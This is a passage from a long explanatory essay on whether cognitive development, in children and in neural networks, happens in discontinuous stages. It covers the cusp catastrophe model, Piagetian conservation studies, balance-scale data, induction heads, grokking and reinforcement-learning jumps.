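There are three solutions as long as 27b² is less than 4a³, which for a = 3 means that b is between −2 and 2. A girl who starts as a nonconserver might slowly gain capacity, which raises b. At b = 1.9 she still has a resting point at −1.18 and stays near it. At b = 2.1 that point no longer exists, so this small increase in b moves her to the only one left, at 2.01. If the task then becomes more misleading and b falls, she stays near the upper resting point even below b = 2, and drops back only when b reaches −2.

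When a is negative, none of this happens. With a = −3, b values of −4, 0 and 4 each give one solution (−1, 0 and 1 respectively), and X moves smoothly between them.

Some ordinary growth curves are steep enough to look like a jump, but they have only one value of X for each setting of the causes. The cusp model has a range of settings where X has two stable values with an unstable one between them, so X jumps when it switches from one stable value to the other. The model also gives Piaget's vague idea of balance a definite form.

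The psychology is less certain than the mathematics. Van der Maas and Molenaar called their model preliminary, largely because they were unsure what "cognitive capacity" should be. It might be short-term memory, maturation, or learning about quantities. They also had to assume how the two forces change with age, because the equation alone does not determine the order. In their account, very young children guess because neither force is strong. Then the pull of appearances grows and scores fall below chance, and later cognitive capacity catches up.

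### The eight signs

One can test for a discontinuity without settling these questions. A system of this kind should show eight signs, which van der Maas and Molenaar took from earlier work by Robert Gilmore.

| Sign | What it looks like | Does it distinguish a discontinuity from fast, continuous growth? |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden jump | Performance changes by a large amount in a short time | No |
| Bimodality | Scores pile up at two values, with few in between | No |
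| Inaccessibility | The values in between are unstable, so nobody can stay there | Yes |
| Hysteresis | The switch happens at a different point going up than coming down | Yes |
| Divergence | Two learners who start almost alike end up far apart, although the same forces act on both | Yes |
| Anomalous variance | Performance becomes erratic near the switch, sometimes with odd in-between strategies | Yes, because rival models did not predict it |
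| Divergence of linear response | A small disturbance has an unusually large effect near the switch | It seems so |
| Critical slowing down | Performance takes unusually long to recover from a disturbance near the switch | It seems so |

Van der Maas and Molenaar considered the sudden jump and bimodality necessary but not sufficient. Without them there is probably no discontinuity, but rapid continuous growth produces them too. If children improve quickly between two ages, most of those tested will be well before or well after the change, and their scores will form two clusters. Van der Maas and Molenaar considered the other six signs necessary and sufficient, at least against the rival models of conservation then available. Van der Maas has since become more cautious, and writes in his Santa Fe Institute textbook that no single sign is enough, though inaccessibility and hysteresis together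 are convincing.

The last three signs have a common cause. As the switch approaches, the pull back towards the resting point weakens. For the girl in the example, the strength of this pull is 3X² − a, which falls from 6 when b = 0 (at X = −1.73) to about 1.2 when b = 1.9 (at X = −1.18), so she recovers from a small disturbance about five times more slowly. In principle, this slowing would warn an observer that a jump was near. Van der Maas is doubtful about using it that way, because a useful warning must have few false alarms and few misses, and psychological data are noisy.

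Hysteresis is also hard to demonstrate. Random disturbances can make a learner switch early in both directions, and enough of them can make the two switching points coincide. People who are merely slow to report a change can also appear to show hysteresis when there is none. But testing for hysteresis or divergence comes close to what Brainerd wanted, because researchers have to decide what the causes are and change them deliberately, whereas the other signs can be seen in behaviour alone.

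It is therefore a mistake to argue about how fast a change must be to count as sudden. An ice age can take hundreds of years to begin and still be a transition between two stable states. The Santa Fe Institute textbook proposes stopping the cause halfway to see whether the change continues. A system in a real transition will carry on to the next stable state, while one that was growing continuously will stay where it is. Halting an AI model's training would not test this, because the model would stop learning and keep its intermediate score in either case. The developer would have to hold the conditions fixed and let the learning continue.

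Even a perfect result would concern only one ability. Children do seem to learn a particular conservation task rather suddenly, but two years can pass between conserving number and conserving volume, which would not happen if they were entering a general stage. Van der Maas set out as a doctoral student to prove Piaget's hypothesis, and now calls it "debatable" whether he succeeded.

The eight signs are not specific to children. Raijmakers, Van Koten and Molenaar's *On the validity of simulating stagewise development by means of PDP networks* applied tests from catastrophe theory to an artificial neural network as it learned to solve balance-scale problems.

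### Tests for a capability level

Someone who believes that a capability level is a stage should be able to produce results like these:

- Large changes in performance remain when testers measure more often and use a finer score.
- The scores of many agents form two groups, even when the sample includes plenty of agents of intermediate size, age and training.
- Agents do not settle at intermediate performance when conditions stay fixed and learning continues.
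- When testers slowly increase the help they give and then slowly withdraw it, the agent switches at different points. They have to do this within one continuous run, because an agent that starts afresh each time has no history to carry over.
- Different abilities change at the same time. A correlation between them is not enough.
- Agents acquire the abilities in a fixed order, although the definition of the later ability does not include the earlier one.
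- An agent's level predicts its performance on tasks that played no part in assigning the level, and does so better than an overall score would.

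## Following one learner through time

The most direct way to look for a sudden change is to test the same learner repeatedly. Researchers had run thousands of conservation studies by the early 1990s, but mostly compared different children at different ages. Van der Maas and Molenaar knew of no study that had convincingly shown a sudden change in a child, so they ran their own.

### Eleven sessions at the computer

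They put a computer in each of four classes at one school and followed 101 pupils, aged 6 to 10, through 11 sessions over seven months. The children worked alone, watching liquid move between glasses on the screen and pressing a key for "this side more", "equal" or "that side more". In three items the amounts were equal and the heights differed, as in Piaget's task. In three others the amounts differed but the liquid ended up equally high in both glasses, so a child who looked only at height would wrongly answer "equal". Two easy items identified children who were guessing. In a separate trial with 94 children, the computer test and the usual interview classified 79 of them the same way.

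Over the seven months, 31 pupils answered like a nonconserver in some sessions and like a conserver in others. In 24 of them the score rose sharply between two sessions, usually about three weeks apart. Van der Maas and Molenaar lined up these 24 records so that every child's rise fell at the same point. They then ran a regression to see whether a step at that point or a straight line through the sessions explained the scores better. The step had a t-value of 20.25 and the line only 1.57. (A t-value is an estimate divided by its uncertainty, and anything below about 2 could easily be chance.)

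The children were chosen because their scores had risen sharply, and the step was then put exactly where each rise was. That method might make anyone's progress look like a jump.

Choosing and aligning the records does exaggerate a jump to some extent. An invented girl who improves slowly, with good and bad days, might score 1, 2, 1, 2, 4, 3, 4, 5, 4, 5 and 6. Her biggest gain comes between the fourth and fifth sessions, and a step placed there accounts for 76% of the variation in her scores, although she never jumped. But when the step and a straight line go into the same regression, as in the study, her line has a t-value of 3.1 and her step only 1.6. The real children showed the reverse. The method wouldn't hide a slow climb over seven months, because the scores would still be climbing before and after the step.

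The objection does hold against the stronger conclusion that the change is discontinuous. A child who improved smoothly over the fortnight between two sessions would leave the same record as one who changed overnight, and van der Maas and Molenaar concede that a fast continuous rise would fit their data. Missing records make this problem worse, because the regression used 186 of a possible 264 records and some gaps between sessions were therefore longer than three weeks. One child did switch during a pause of about 30 seconds in the middle of a session, which is hard to describe as growth, but this is a single case. A fairer test would use half the items to locate each child's jump and the other half to measure it.

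The other 70 pupils had the same average score at the end as at the beginning. If conservation developed gradually, the scores of the nonconservers among them should have risen slowly. This is weaker evidence against gradual development than it seems, because any child who improved enough to answer like a conserver would have been counted among the 31, and the conservers among the 70 had little room to improve.

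The children in transition also used a strategy of answering "equal" to every item, even when the amounts differed. They accounted for 15 of its 27 uses, and seven of them used it just before they began to conserve. Perhaps they had discovered that pouring does not change the amount and applied this too widely. Two other measures of erratic behaviour did not distinguish this group from the other children.

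The test for hysteresis gave the cusp model little support. An experimenter rolled a ball of clay into a sausage 10 cm long, then 20, 40 and 80, then back through the same lengths, asking each time how its weight compared with that of an unchanged ball. If the model is right, a child who changes her answer at some length on the way up should not change back on the way down until the sausage is shorter than that. Of 65 children, 43 were right throughout. Eight others, two of whom took the test more than once, produced eleven patterns that van der Maas and Molenaar counted as a jump or hysteresis. Only two of the eleven show the predicted delay. In five the child switched back too early, in one she switched at the same length both ways, and in three she switched only once. A computer version using liquid produced four hysteresis patterns among 80 children. Van der Maas and Molenaar called the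 clay results "not conclusive", which seems to understate how poorly they fit the model.

### Old strategies that linger

Siegler also tests children at close intervals, as he did in a 1995 study of the conservation of number. He sees children advancing in overlapping waves, with old and new strategies coexisting for long periods, rather than in the jumps that van der Maas and Molenaar see. Science News reports that children who try several strategies, even wrong ones, often learn more than children who have only one or two correct ones. On this view, the mixture helps children learn, so researchers who treat it as noise discard useful evidence.

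The two research programmes disagree less than they seem to. The computer study gave each child one label per session, for the strategy that best matched their answers. With three items of each kind, a child who judged two by height and got the third right would still be labelled as judging by height, so the labels hide much of the mixing that Siegler looks for. The scores do not have this problem, and they rose steeply. But a new strategy could spread from a few answers to nearly all within three weeks, and both programmes could cite that child as evidence for their view.

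They do differ on intermediate performance. In the cusp model it is unstable, so a child cannot stay at that level. If children can mix strategies for months while their circumstances stay the same, the model is wrong for that skill, however steeply performance rises at the end.

### A network on the balance scale

Psychologists asked the same question about artificial neural networks long before language models existed. Raijmakers and colleagues repeated a well-known simulation in which a network learns to predict which side of a balance scale will go down. When they applied tests from catastrophe theory in 1996, they found no evidence of stage transitions, although the same kind of analysis had found such evidence in children. A second experiment suggested that the network had learned links between inputs and answers rather than an underlying rule.

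The 1996 study left open the possibility that other network designs would have discontinuities. In *Modeling developmental transitions in adaptive resonance theory*, Raijmakers and Molenaar (2004) found them in a different type of network. As they gradually changed how far its connections reached, its activity switched at certain points from one pattern to another, for example from a single active unit to several. They made these changes by hand, so the result shows that a network can have discontinuities but not whether learning would lead it across one. The 1996 result is also limited, because it concerns one small design and can't settle the question for modern networks.

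### Learning to copy

Modern language models are in some ways better subjects than children. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. Researchers can test each copy as often as they like without teaching it anything, and they can also examine its internal workings.

The classic case is a copying skill. If a text mentions "Anna Kowalska" and later repeats "Anna", a model can predict that "Kowalska" comes next. It does this with two kinds of attention head, components that draw on earlier text. A previous-token head records which word came before each word. An induction head uses that record to find where the current word last appeared and predicts the word that followed it. Olsson and colleagues reported in 2022 that induction heads form within a short stretch of training, and that the model's use of earlier text improves as they form.

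*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) follows this process through public checkpoints of three model families. In Pythia, a family of small open models, the checkpoint after about 1.07 billion tokens already had a previous-token head but could barely copy. By the next checkpoint examined, after about 2.1 billion tokens, the copying advantage had risen from 0.02 to 9.7 on a logarithmic scale, a factor of roughly 16,000 in the probability given to the right token.

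About half of all the training so far took place between those two checkpoints, so, as with the three-week gap, what looks like a jump could have been a more gradual change. Howe also trained small models and tested them more often, and in those models copying improved a little before it rose sharply. The previous-token head appeared even earlier, typically 975 training steps (about 15% of the run) before the sharp rise.

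The skill therefore appears abruptly, although its parts develop at different times. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, warns that behavioural tests of intermediate checkpoints offer "limited assurance about the final model", because a capability can appear suddenly while its mechanism builds up gradually. Watching for the first part of the mechanism gives more notice, provided someone knows what the parts are. It can also raise false alarms. Howe built an artificial language in which previous-token heads, the first part of the copying mechanism, are useful for something else. In ten runs where copying could not develop, the heads formed anyway and triggered a false alarm every time. Requiring early signs of copying as well eliminated the false alarms.

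The skill can also fade. In the smallest Pythia model, the score for induction heads fell from 0.93 to 0.36 later in training. In Piaget's theory, by contrast, children do not fall back from a stage once they have reached it.

### Grokking

Researchers have trained some small networks on clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 = 2 because the numbers start again after 12, while holding back some of the sums. The networks soon get every training sum right but do poorly on the rest. Then, after much more training with no apparent progress, their scores on the unseen sums rise sharply. Researchers call this grokking.

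In 2023 Nanda and colleagues found that one such network did its sums by turning numbers into rotations around a circle. They then measured how far this method had developed at each point in training. It grew steadily while the score on unseen sums stayed low. The score jumped late in training, as the network shed its memorised answers, but the method behind it had changed much more smoothly.

That doesn't rule out a discontinuity, because a system can change gradually for a long time and then shift abruptly. Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, argue that grokking networks are stuck. They trained a network with 170 parameters on two patterns. From a random start, it learned both in about ten passes through the data. They also started it from a copy that had learned only one pattern under a heavier penalty on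 large parameters. With the original penalty restored, the network remained in that state for about 5,500 passes and then abruptly learned the second pattern.

Both networks trained under the same conditions, so the difference came from where they started. The cusp model requires this dependence on the starting point, and a merely steep curve cannot produce it. The randomness of training on a few examples at a time eventually freed the stuck network. When Ersoy and Wiesner reduced this randomness, the time to escape grew exponentially, as it should if chance has to push the network over a barrier.

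They had deliberately put the network in the poorer state, though, and a network with a random start did not get stuck. Grokking is also usually described as starting with memorisation, but their network is too simple to memorise its examples. The experiment is good evidence that two stable states can exist in a network, but much weaker evidence that ordinary grokking passes between them.

In *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the change gets sharper as the system gets bigger, as a true phase transition does. They trained networks on larger and larger clocks, the largest with 397 hours, and varied the share of sums used in training. The change did get sharper, and their statistics strongly favoured a transition over a simple smooth alternative. They could not determine whether it was the kind of transition in which two stable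 states exist side by side, as with water and steam. Only that kind would be a discontinuity between two stable states. They compared where separate runs ended up, so their result does not show what any one network went through during training.

### Stages over a whole training run

Hoogland and colleagues tried to divide the entire training of a small language model into stages using the local learning coefficient, which measures the complexity of the model's current solution from the shape of the error landscape around it. According to *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025), the model first learns common pairs of tokens, then longer patterns. Previous-token heads begin to form in the third stage and induction heads in the fourth, but nobody determined the main change in the fifth.

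This partly answers Brainerd's complaint about circular explanations, because the coefficient is measured separately from what the model can do. But the fifth stage is a warning that a method can find a boundary before anyone knows what it separates. The order of the third and fourth stages is also less impressive than it seems. An induction head uses what previous-token heads supply, so the order follows from how the skill works. Howe trained five single-layer networks, which cannot chain the two kinds of head together, and none learned to copy.

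*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) later reported similar patterns in more models. A model's predictions first follow how common each word is, then shift towards common five-word sequences, and then settle. Every model examined went through these three phases, but larger models went through them earlier in the Pythia family and later in another. A developer who knew when a small model went through the phases would therefore not know when to expect them in a larger one.

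Some transitions may also soften as models get larger. *Self-organized learning emerges from coherent coupling of critical neurons* (2025) reports a sharp reorganisation of connections early in training that "gradually diminishes for larger models". The transition is continuous, with no barrier to cross. This finding concerns one measure of connectivity and isn't direct evidence about skills, but it is a reason not to assume that a transition seen in a toy network will be more dramatic in a large one.

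### Learning by reward

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and receives a reward when they work. Stages in this kind of training would matter more for agents than stages anywhere else in AI.

Stages do appear in a very small case. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, trained an agent to find cheese on a grid. The cheese was in the top-left corner about a third of the time and otherwise could be anywhere. At first the agent moved up and left at random. Then it headed reliably for the top-left region, passing through the cheese if it could. Finally it went straight to the cheese wherever it was. Performance improved sharply at each change, and the complexity of the agent's solution rose at the same moments. The middle policy was a distinct way of behaving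 that the agent kept up for a while.

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) found a more dramatic jump in a language model with 4 billion parameters. They invented a type of programming problem that the model could not have seen before, and it failed every problem even with 128 attempts at each. Training that rewarded only complete solutions failed because the model never earned a reward. So they first rewarded it for each test case its programs passed, and then switched to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 more steps the model solved fewer than 1% of the problems, and then its success rate jumped to nearly 100%.

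The training procedure could explain this without a new stage of reasoning. Each step included 768 attempts. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds, the model gets a success to learn from in only about half of its steps, while at 10% it gets about 77 in every step. Learning therefore speeds up as the success rate rises, and such a process produces a long flat stretch and a steep rise without needing two stable states.

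Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026) make a similar point in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, using theory and experiments on multiplication. When the numbers in the training problems came in many closely spaced lengths, models progressed steadily from short problems to long ones. When the lengths were far apart, models made no progress on the longer problems for a long time and then improved suddenly, or never improved. If the lengths are close together, each problem is easy enough to learn once the model has mastered the one before, but a model can cross a wide gap only by luck.

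The same learner can develop smoothly or in leaps depending on which problems its trainers choose, so a leap doesn't necessarily mean the learner has entered a new stage. This is probably the most important correction to the early work on jumps. It also means developers have some control over how much warning they get.

### Has anyone tested modern networks for hysteresis?

Researchers have followed single learners through time, though mostly in small systems or in ways that fall short of the full test. In *The Viscosity of Logic*, Pollanen (2026) comes closest with a sizeable language model, training Mistral-7B (7 billion parameters) to prefer some answers over others. One setting controls how hard this training pushes. Some copies trained for 200 steps at a setting of 0.01, while others trained for 200 steps at 0.02 and then 200 at 0.01. On a few logic questions, the first group averaged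 0.29 and the second −0.12, where a positive score means favouring the right answer.

Pollanen calls this hysteresis. But the second group had twice as much training, and Pollanen reports no comparison group that spent all 400 steps at 0.01, so the extra training alone might explain the loss. The experiment used only five pairs of runs and three logic questions. Nobody moved the setting up and down within one run to find two switching points. In a separate sweep of the same setting, another model of similar size, Qwen-1.5-7B, changed smoothly.

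A full loop exists for a simpler kind of network that generates images. *Cascade of phase transitions in the training of Energy-based models* (2024) describes stopping training at chosen points and slowly pushing the network's output one way, then the other, then back, starting each step from where the last one ended. This is the right procedure, but it examines the network's states after training has stopped, not the gain or loss of a skill.

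Training can also leave traces that don't show in behaviour. In *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026), image classifiers with different training histories reached similar accuracy once their training conditions became the same, but their internal representations still differed after 50,000 further updates. The paper rightly distinguishes this from classical hysteresis, since the networks would have performed nearly alike on a test of their abilities.

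Critical slowing down has had even less attention. *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability* (2024) derives it in a solvable model, where training lingers near an almost stable solution before moving on. *Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages* (2024) reports it in a language model from around the hundredth training step, but there the term means that the statistics of the generated text take longer to settle. The test that would matter for safety is to disturb a skill slightly, time its recovery at successive checkpoints, and see whether recovery slows before a jump. No one seems to have run that test on large language models yet.

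### One skill at a time

Nearly all of these studies follow one skill. Van der Maas and Molenaar followed the conservation of liquid, Howe followed copying, and Sun and colleagues followed one family of puzzles. Focusing on one skill is sensible because catching a jump takes frequent tests and a good idea of where to look. The best of these studies can show that a skill changed quickly, and with the right interventions they could show that it passed between two stable states. But because they didn't test other skills, they cannot show that the learner as a whole moved up a level.

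Even one skill may be too coarse a unit. Pollanen's three logic questions included two syllogisms, and scores on those two tended to move in opposite directions across training settings. Averaging the three questions into a single logic score would have hidden this.

*ZGCM-1* (2026) describes how the developers of an open model gave successive checkpoints from the same training run a fixed set of tests covering knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and coding. Mathematics and coding both improved, but their gains were "concentrated in different intervals". If the model had entered a new general stage, those gains should have come at the same time.

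## How scores are spread across many learners

Tracking one child takes months, and tracking one AI model requires access to saved checkpoints. Testing many learners once is much easier, and it shows whether their scores are bimodal, meaning that they cluster around two values. Bimodality is a necessary but not sufficient sign of a discontinuity, and a well-known set of balance-scale scores shows why.

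### Four problems and 779 people

Visser and Speekenbrink (2014), in *It's a Catastrophe!*, analysed 779 people's answers to four balance-scale problems. Each problem had the same number of weights on both sides of the scale but at different distances from the pivot, and participants said whether the scale would tip left, tip right or balance. Someone who only counts the weights will say it balances and be wrong every time.

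Most people got either all four right (449) or none right (202). Only 128 were in between: 30 got one right, 31 got two and 67 got three.

Visser and Speekenbrink compared three explanations of test scores. In the simplest, everyone has the same chance of getting a problem right. In the second, the chance rises smoothly with age, from 15.3% at age 6 to 95.5% at 16. The third, a latent class model, explains the scores by two separate groups that nobody can observe directly. One group, 69% of people, is right 95% of the time, and the other 31% are right 5% of the time.

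They compared the models using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which measures how badly a model fits and adds a penalty for every adjustable parameter, so lower is better. The single-group model scored 3,577, the model with a smooth effect of age 2,647, and the two-group model 1,822. Statisticians usually treat a gap of 10 as strong evidence, so these figures strongly favor the two-group model.

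But the age model is a weak comparison, because it gives all children of the same age the same chance of solving a problem. At about nine and a half that chance is one half, so a child would get one, two or three of the four problems right seven times out of eight. Very few people of any age scored like that. Ability could still grow gradually if some nine-year-olds were better at the problems than others. The age model's poor fit shows that people of the same age differ a lot, which is compatible with two groups and also with a continuous range of ability.

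### Two peaks from one ability

If a thousand adults each try four times to jump over a bar one metre high, most will clear it every time or never, so their scores will pile up at 0 and 4 even though jumping ability varies continuously. The two peaks appear because all four attempts are the same task and that task separates people sharply. Someone who can jump 1.2 metres will hardly ever fail, and someone who can jump only 80 centimetres will never succeed. If the four bars were set at different heights, the same adults' scores would be more spread out.

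The four balance-scale problems are also nearly the same task. Visser and Speekenbrink did not fit a latent trait model, in which one hidden quantity varies continuously from person to person, but their published counts are enough to fit one. A standard choice is the beta-binomial, which gives each person their own chance of success and describes the spread of those chances with two parameters, one fewer than the two-group model has. Its BIC is about 1,789, more than 30 points lower than the two-group model's, and a lower BIC is better.

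| Problems right | People | Mean age | Expected from one group | Expected from two groups | Expected from a continuous ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 202 | 9.1 | 9 | 197 | 197 |
| 1 | 30 | 10.9 | 75 | 42 | 44 |
| 2 | 31 | 10.6 | 228 | 11 | 37 |
| 3 | 67 | 11.9 | 309 | 92 | 50 |
| 4 | 449 | 13.1 | 157 | 438 | 452 |

The two-group model fits worst in the middle row, where it predicts 11 people but there were 31. In the continuous model, most people find all four problems either trivial or hopeless, but about a fifth have a chance of success between 10% and 90%, a range in which the two-group model has nobody.

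The ages are also evidence against two clean groups. People with one right answer were nearly two years older on average than people with none. If there were only two groups, their ages should be about the same, because nearly everyone with one right answer would belong to the lower group and have made a lucky guess. Just 30 people had one right answer, so this evidence is only suggestive.

These results don't prove that the ability is continuous. The continuous model doesn't fit perfectly either, and the group model could be given a third group for people who are partway through the change. That model would have five adjustable numbers, but the data are five counts that must add up to 779, so only four of them are independent. The scores are too coarse to show whether the ability is continuous or people fall into distinct groups.

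The number of peaks in the distribution of ability depends on the scale. Test designers usually express ability as the logarithm of the odds of success, and on that scale the fitted distribution of continuous ability has one peak. If the same abilities are expressed as percentage chances of success, the distribution has two peaks, one near 0% and one near 100%.

Tests for other signs of a discontinuity give better evidence of one on the balance scale. Jansen and van der Maas (2001), in *Evidence for the Phase Transition from Rule I to Rule II*, studied the point at which children stop attending only to the number of weights and begin to consider distance. They tested for five signs of a discontinuity and found four. Only two of the eight signs can come from rapid continuous growth, so it can't explain at least two of the four they found. The change is therefore one of the better candidates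 for a real discontinuity in children, although it concerns only one rule on one task.

Some of those signs can't be detected in a snapshot. Visser and Speekenbrink could test for divergence in a survey of political attitudes because it also recorded how involved people were. Two hidden groups had the same average position among people with little involvement (2.93 on a five-point scale), but averaged 2.31 and 4.32 among highly involved people. The two-group model's BIC was better by only three points, though. Testing for hysteresis required a series of trials from the same person, because one trial from each of a thousand people could not have revealed it. They used data from one adult, who decided whether strings of letters were words while the reward shifted back and forth between speed and accuracy. This person switched from fast guessing to careful answers when the weight on accuracy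 rose to 0.46, and went back to guessing only when it fell to 0.21.

### Why correlations cannot decide

Researchers with many different tests often look at how the scores correlate, but Molenaar and von Eye showed in *On the Arbitrary Nature of Latent Variables* (1994) that latent class and latent trait models can fit the same correlations.

Suppose half the pupils in a school belong to a group that averages 40 on each of three tests, and half to a group that averages 60. Luck also moves every score up or down, with a standard deviation of 10. The correlation between any two tests will be 0.5. Now suppose a second school has no groups, and its pupils' ability follows a bell curve with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. If luck affects scores by the same amount, the correlation, average and overall spread will be the same as in the first school. An analyst who has only these figures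 can't tell the two schools apart.

In the school with two groups, the scores on any one test have a single broad peak, because the groups overlap so much. Two peaks appear only if you average each pupil's three scores, which cancels some of the luck. So you can't tell from the number of peaks alone whether there are real groups, because a continuous ability can also produce two peaks.

The full pattern of answers contains more information than the correlations and often helps to distinguish separate classes from a continuous spread, but sometimes even that isn't enough. *Describing disability through individual-level mixture models for multivariate binary data* (2007) discusses a model in which people belong partly to several types at once. This model would suit Siegler's view that children mix strategies on the balance scale. One child might use the right rule on 70% of problems, another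 on 40%, and others anywhere in between. But separate classes could describe the same children, with one class for each possible list of which rule a child used on which problem. Two rules and four problems would make 16 classes. Both descriptions give every pattern of answers the same probability, so no amount of data could favour either.

Hardly anyone would call sixteen classes linked in this way stages. The example still matters in practice, because software that fits only class models will always return classes. An analyst also has to fit continuous models to the same data, and needs a reason to expect the two kinds of model to differ.

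### Wilson's leap

A new way of thinking should help with some problems much more than others. In 1989 Mark Wilson turned this idea into a statistical test called the saltus model, from the Latin for "leap".

It builds on the Rasch model, a common continuous model in which the log-odds of success on an item equal the person's ability, θ, minus the item's difficulty, β. A child with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance on an item of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance on one of difficulty 2. If her ability grows, her chances on both improve, but the second item remains harder than the first by the same amount, as it does for every other child.

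The saltus model divides people into hidden groups and adds a shift, τ, which applies when people in a later group meet certain items:

log-odds of success = θ − β + τ

If τ is 3 for the later group on the second kind of item, a girl in that group with an ability of 1 still has a 73% chance of getting the first item right, but her chance on the second is now 88%. The second item is therefore easier for her than the first, though it was harder for the other child. If this model fits the data clearly better than one with a single group and no shift, something has changed besides the amount of ability.

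Sometimes the shift goes the other way, and items are harder for the more able group. *The Saltus Model*, a short introduction to the method, shows four such items, where the group's extra knowledge misled them into a wrong strategy. This is hard to explain with a single ability, since more of it should never make an item harder.

Another advantage of the method over searching for clusters is that the analyst has to say beforehand how many groups there are and which items should shift (Jeon, 2018, *A Constrained Confirmatory Mixture IRT Model*). The saltus model also lets people within a group differ in ability, whereas ordinary latent class models assume they are all the same. It can therefore represent both gradual growth within a stage and a leap between stages, as Piaget's theory seems to require.

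A shift still has other possible explanations. Two items can also swap order of difficulty as ability rises in a continuous model where some items separate people more sharply than others, so the saltus model has to fit the data better than this model too. And the groups may be real without being stages. Native and non-native speakers find different parts of a language test difficult, but native speakers didn't start out as non-native speakers and then move up.

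### What psychologists found when they looked for categories

Outside child development, psychologists have tested for hidden categories hundreds of times, using a family of methods called taxometrics. Typically, an analyst ranks people on one measure, splits the ranking at successive points, and compares the people above and below each split on a second measure. If there are two groups, the difference should be largest when the split falls near the boundary between them. If people instead vary along a continuum, the difference has no such peak in the middle.

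Over time, findings have increasingly favoured continua over categories. *Categories versus dimensions in personality and psychopathology* (Haslam, Holland and Kuppens, 2012) reviewed 311 findings from studies with more than half a million participants. Categories were favoured in 38.9% of them, but in a far smaller share of the more recent ones. By the time *Dimensions over categories* (Haslam, McGrath and colleagues, 2020) was published, many researchers were simulating both kinds of data and checking which kind the real data resembled more. Among 317 findings that used this check, those favouring a continuum outnumbered those favouring categories by five to one. After allowing for topic, studies with the check were 4.88 times more likely to find a continuum than studies without it, which suggests that many of the earlier findings of categories were artefacts of the method.

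As exceptions, Haslam and colleagues named six plausible categories, including problem gambling, alcohol use disorder and autism. The case for autism as a category has since weakened. Toffalini, Calderan and colleagues (2026), in *Categories or dimensions?*, found that most of the evidence for it came from studies that had recruited diagnosed and undiagnosed people separately and then merged them. Across the 14 studies in their review, which also covered ADHD and language disorders, 64.5% of analyses with signs of such merging favoured categories, compared with 14.8% of the others.

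They then simulated the problem with an imaginary population that varied on one continuous trait, treating the top 1% as diagnosed. When they drew 2,000 people at random, a clustering method correctly identified a single group, while the taxometric results tended to point to a continuum but were often inconclusive. But when they drew only 1,000 at random, about 10 of them diagnosed, and added 1,000 more diagnosed people, both kinds of method found two groups every time, and the two-group model's BIC was typically better by about 549 points. A badly chosen sample can therefore produce a large BIC gap even when the population has no separate groups.

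These reviews mostly concern how people differ, for example in personality or mental health, so they can't show whether children develop in stages. But they are a reason to be sceptical when someone finds two groups in a mixed collection of AI models.

### Training the same model many times

AI researchers can repeat a learner's training from the beginning, which psychologists cannot do with a person. Training starts from random numbers determined by a setting called the random seed. Changing the seed usually also changes the order of the training data. Models trained from different seeds have the same design and the same data, so they differ only by chance.

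In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models, 200 of each size, to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the scores formed two clusters, because some models had learned a method that worked on longer numbers and the rest had not. As the models got bigger, the share that succeeded rose gradually.

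The spread of scores across runs can make progress look smooth or sudden, depending on what one plots. Suppose 10%, 30%, 45%, 60% and 90% of runs succeed at five increasing model sizes, and that a successful run scores 80 and a failed one scores 0. The average climbs steadily, from 8 to 24, 36, 48 and 72, but the most common score is 0 for the first three sizes and 80 for the last two. A researcher who trains only one model of each size, as most do, will probably see a jump, but the size at which it appears depends on chance. Zhao and colleagues found that results rose almost in a straight line with some random seeds and jumped with others.

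Siegler warned that an average across children can look like a step even when no child advanced in one. Among these models, the average can look smooth even though nearly every model is clearly in one of two clusters. The clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced right-or-wrong marking with a continuous measure of error.

With one layer, no model could add the longer numbers, even though all of them were perfect on the lengths they had trained on. The successful cluster appeared abruptly at three layers, though most runs at that depth still failed. Zhao and colleagues take this to be the minimum capacity for learning the skill. It is the closest thing in their study to a natural boundary, since it separates models that can learn the method from models that apparently cannot. But models can only have whole numbers of layers, so nobody can check what happens between two and three.

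Training large language models hundreds of times would have been too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5-0.5B, a finished model with half a billion parameters, and replaced some of the parameters near its output with random numbers. They then retrained 80 copies on a mixture of news and multiple-choice exam questions. When 5% of the mixture was exam questions, nearly all the copies scored close to zero. At 10% they split into two clusters, and above 20% they all did about as well as guessing or better. Guessing among four options gives 25%, so a score near zero means that a copy had not learned to answer with one of the letters. The split is therefore mostly between copies that can follow the answer format and copies that can't, which is much less interesting than a split in knowledge or reasoning.

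Their grammar experiment produced a more meaningful split. Models had to turn statements into questions, and their training examples fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a crude rule based on word order. Most models with three layers scored around 70% on sentences where the two rules gave different answers. With six layers, most scored 100% and some scored 0%, so these models consistently followed one rule or the other. This resembles divergence, one of the eight signs, except that models with different seeds do not start out nearly alike.

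### Clusters or different timing?

Scores that form two clusters at the end of training may not reflect a permanent difference between models. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, followed ten seeds at each of five sizes of Pythia through training. In one task, continuing a repeated sequence of numbers, the ability appeared abruptly, but at different points for different seeds, and on average earlier in larger models. Some of the smaller models had not acquired it by the end of training, but all ten seeds at each of the two largest sizes (160 million and 410 million parameters) had.

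A test at the end of training would therefore have split the small models into those that had already suddenly improved and those that had not. A swimming test would split a school class the same way if each child learned to swim within a week, but in different weeks.

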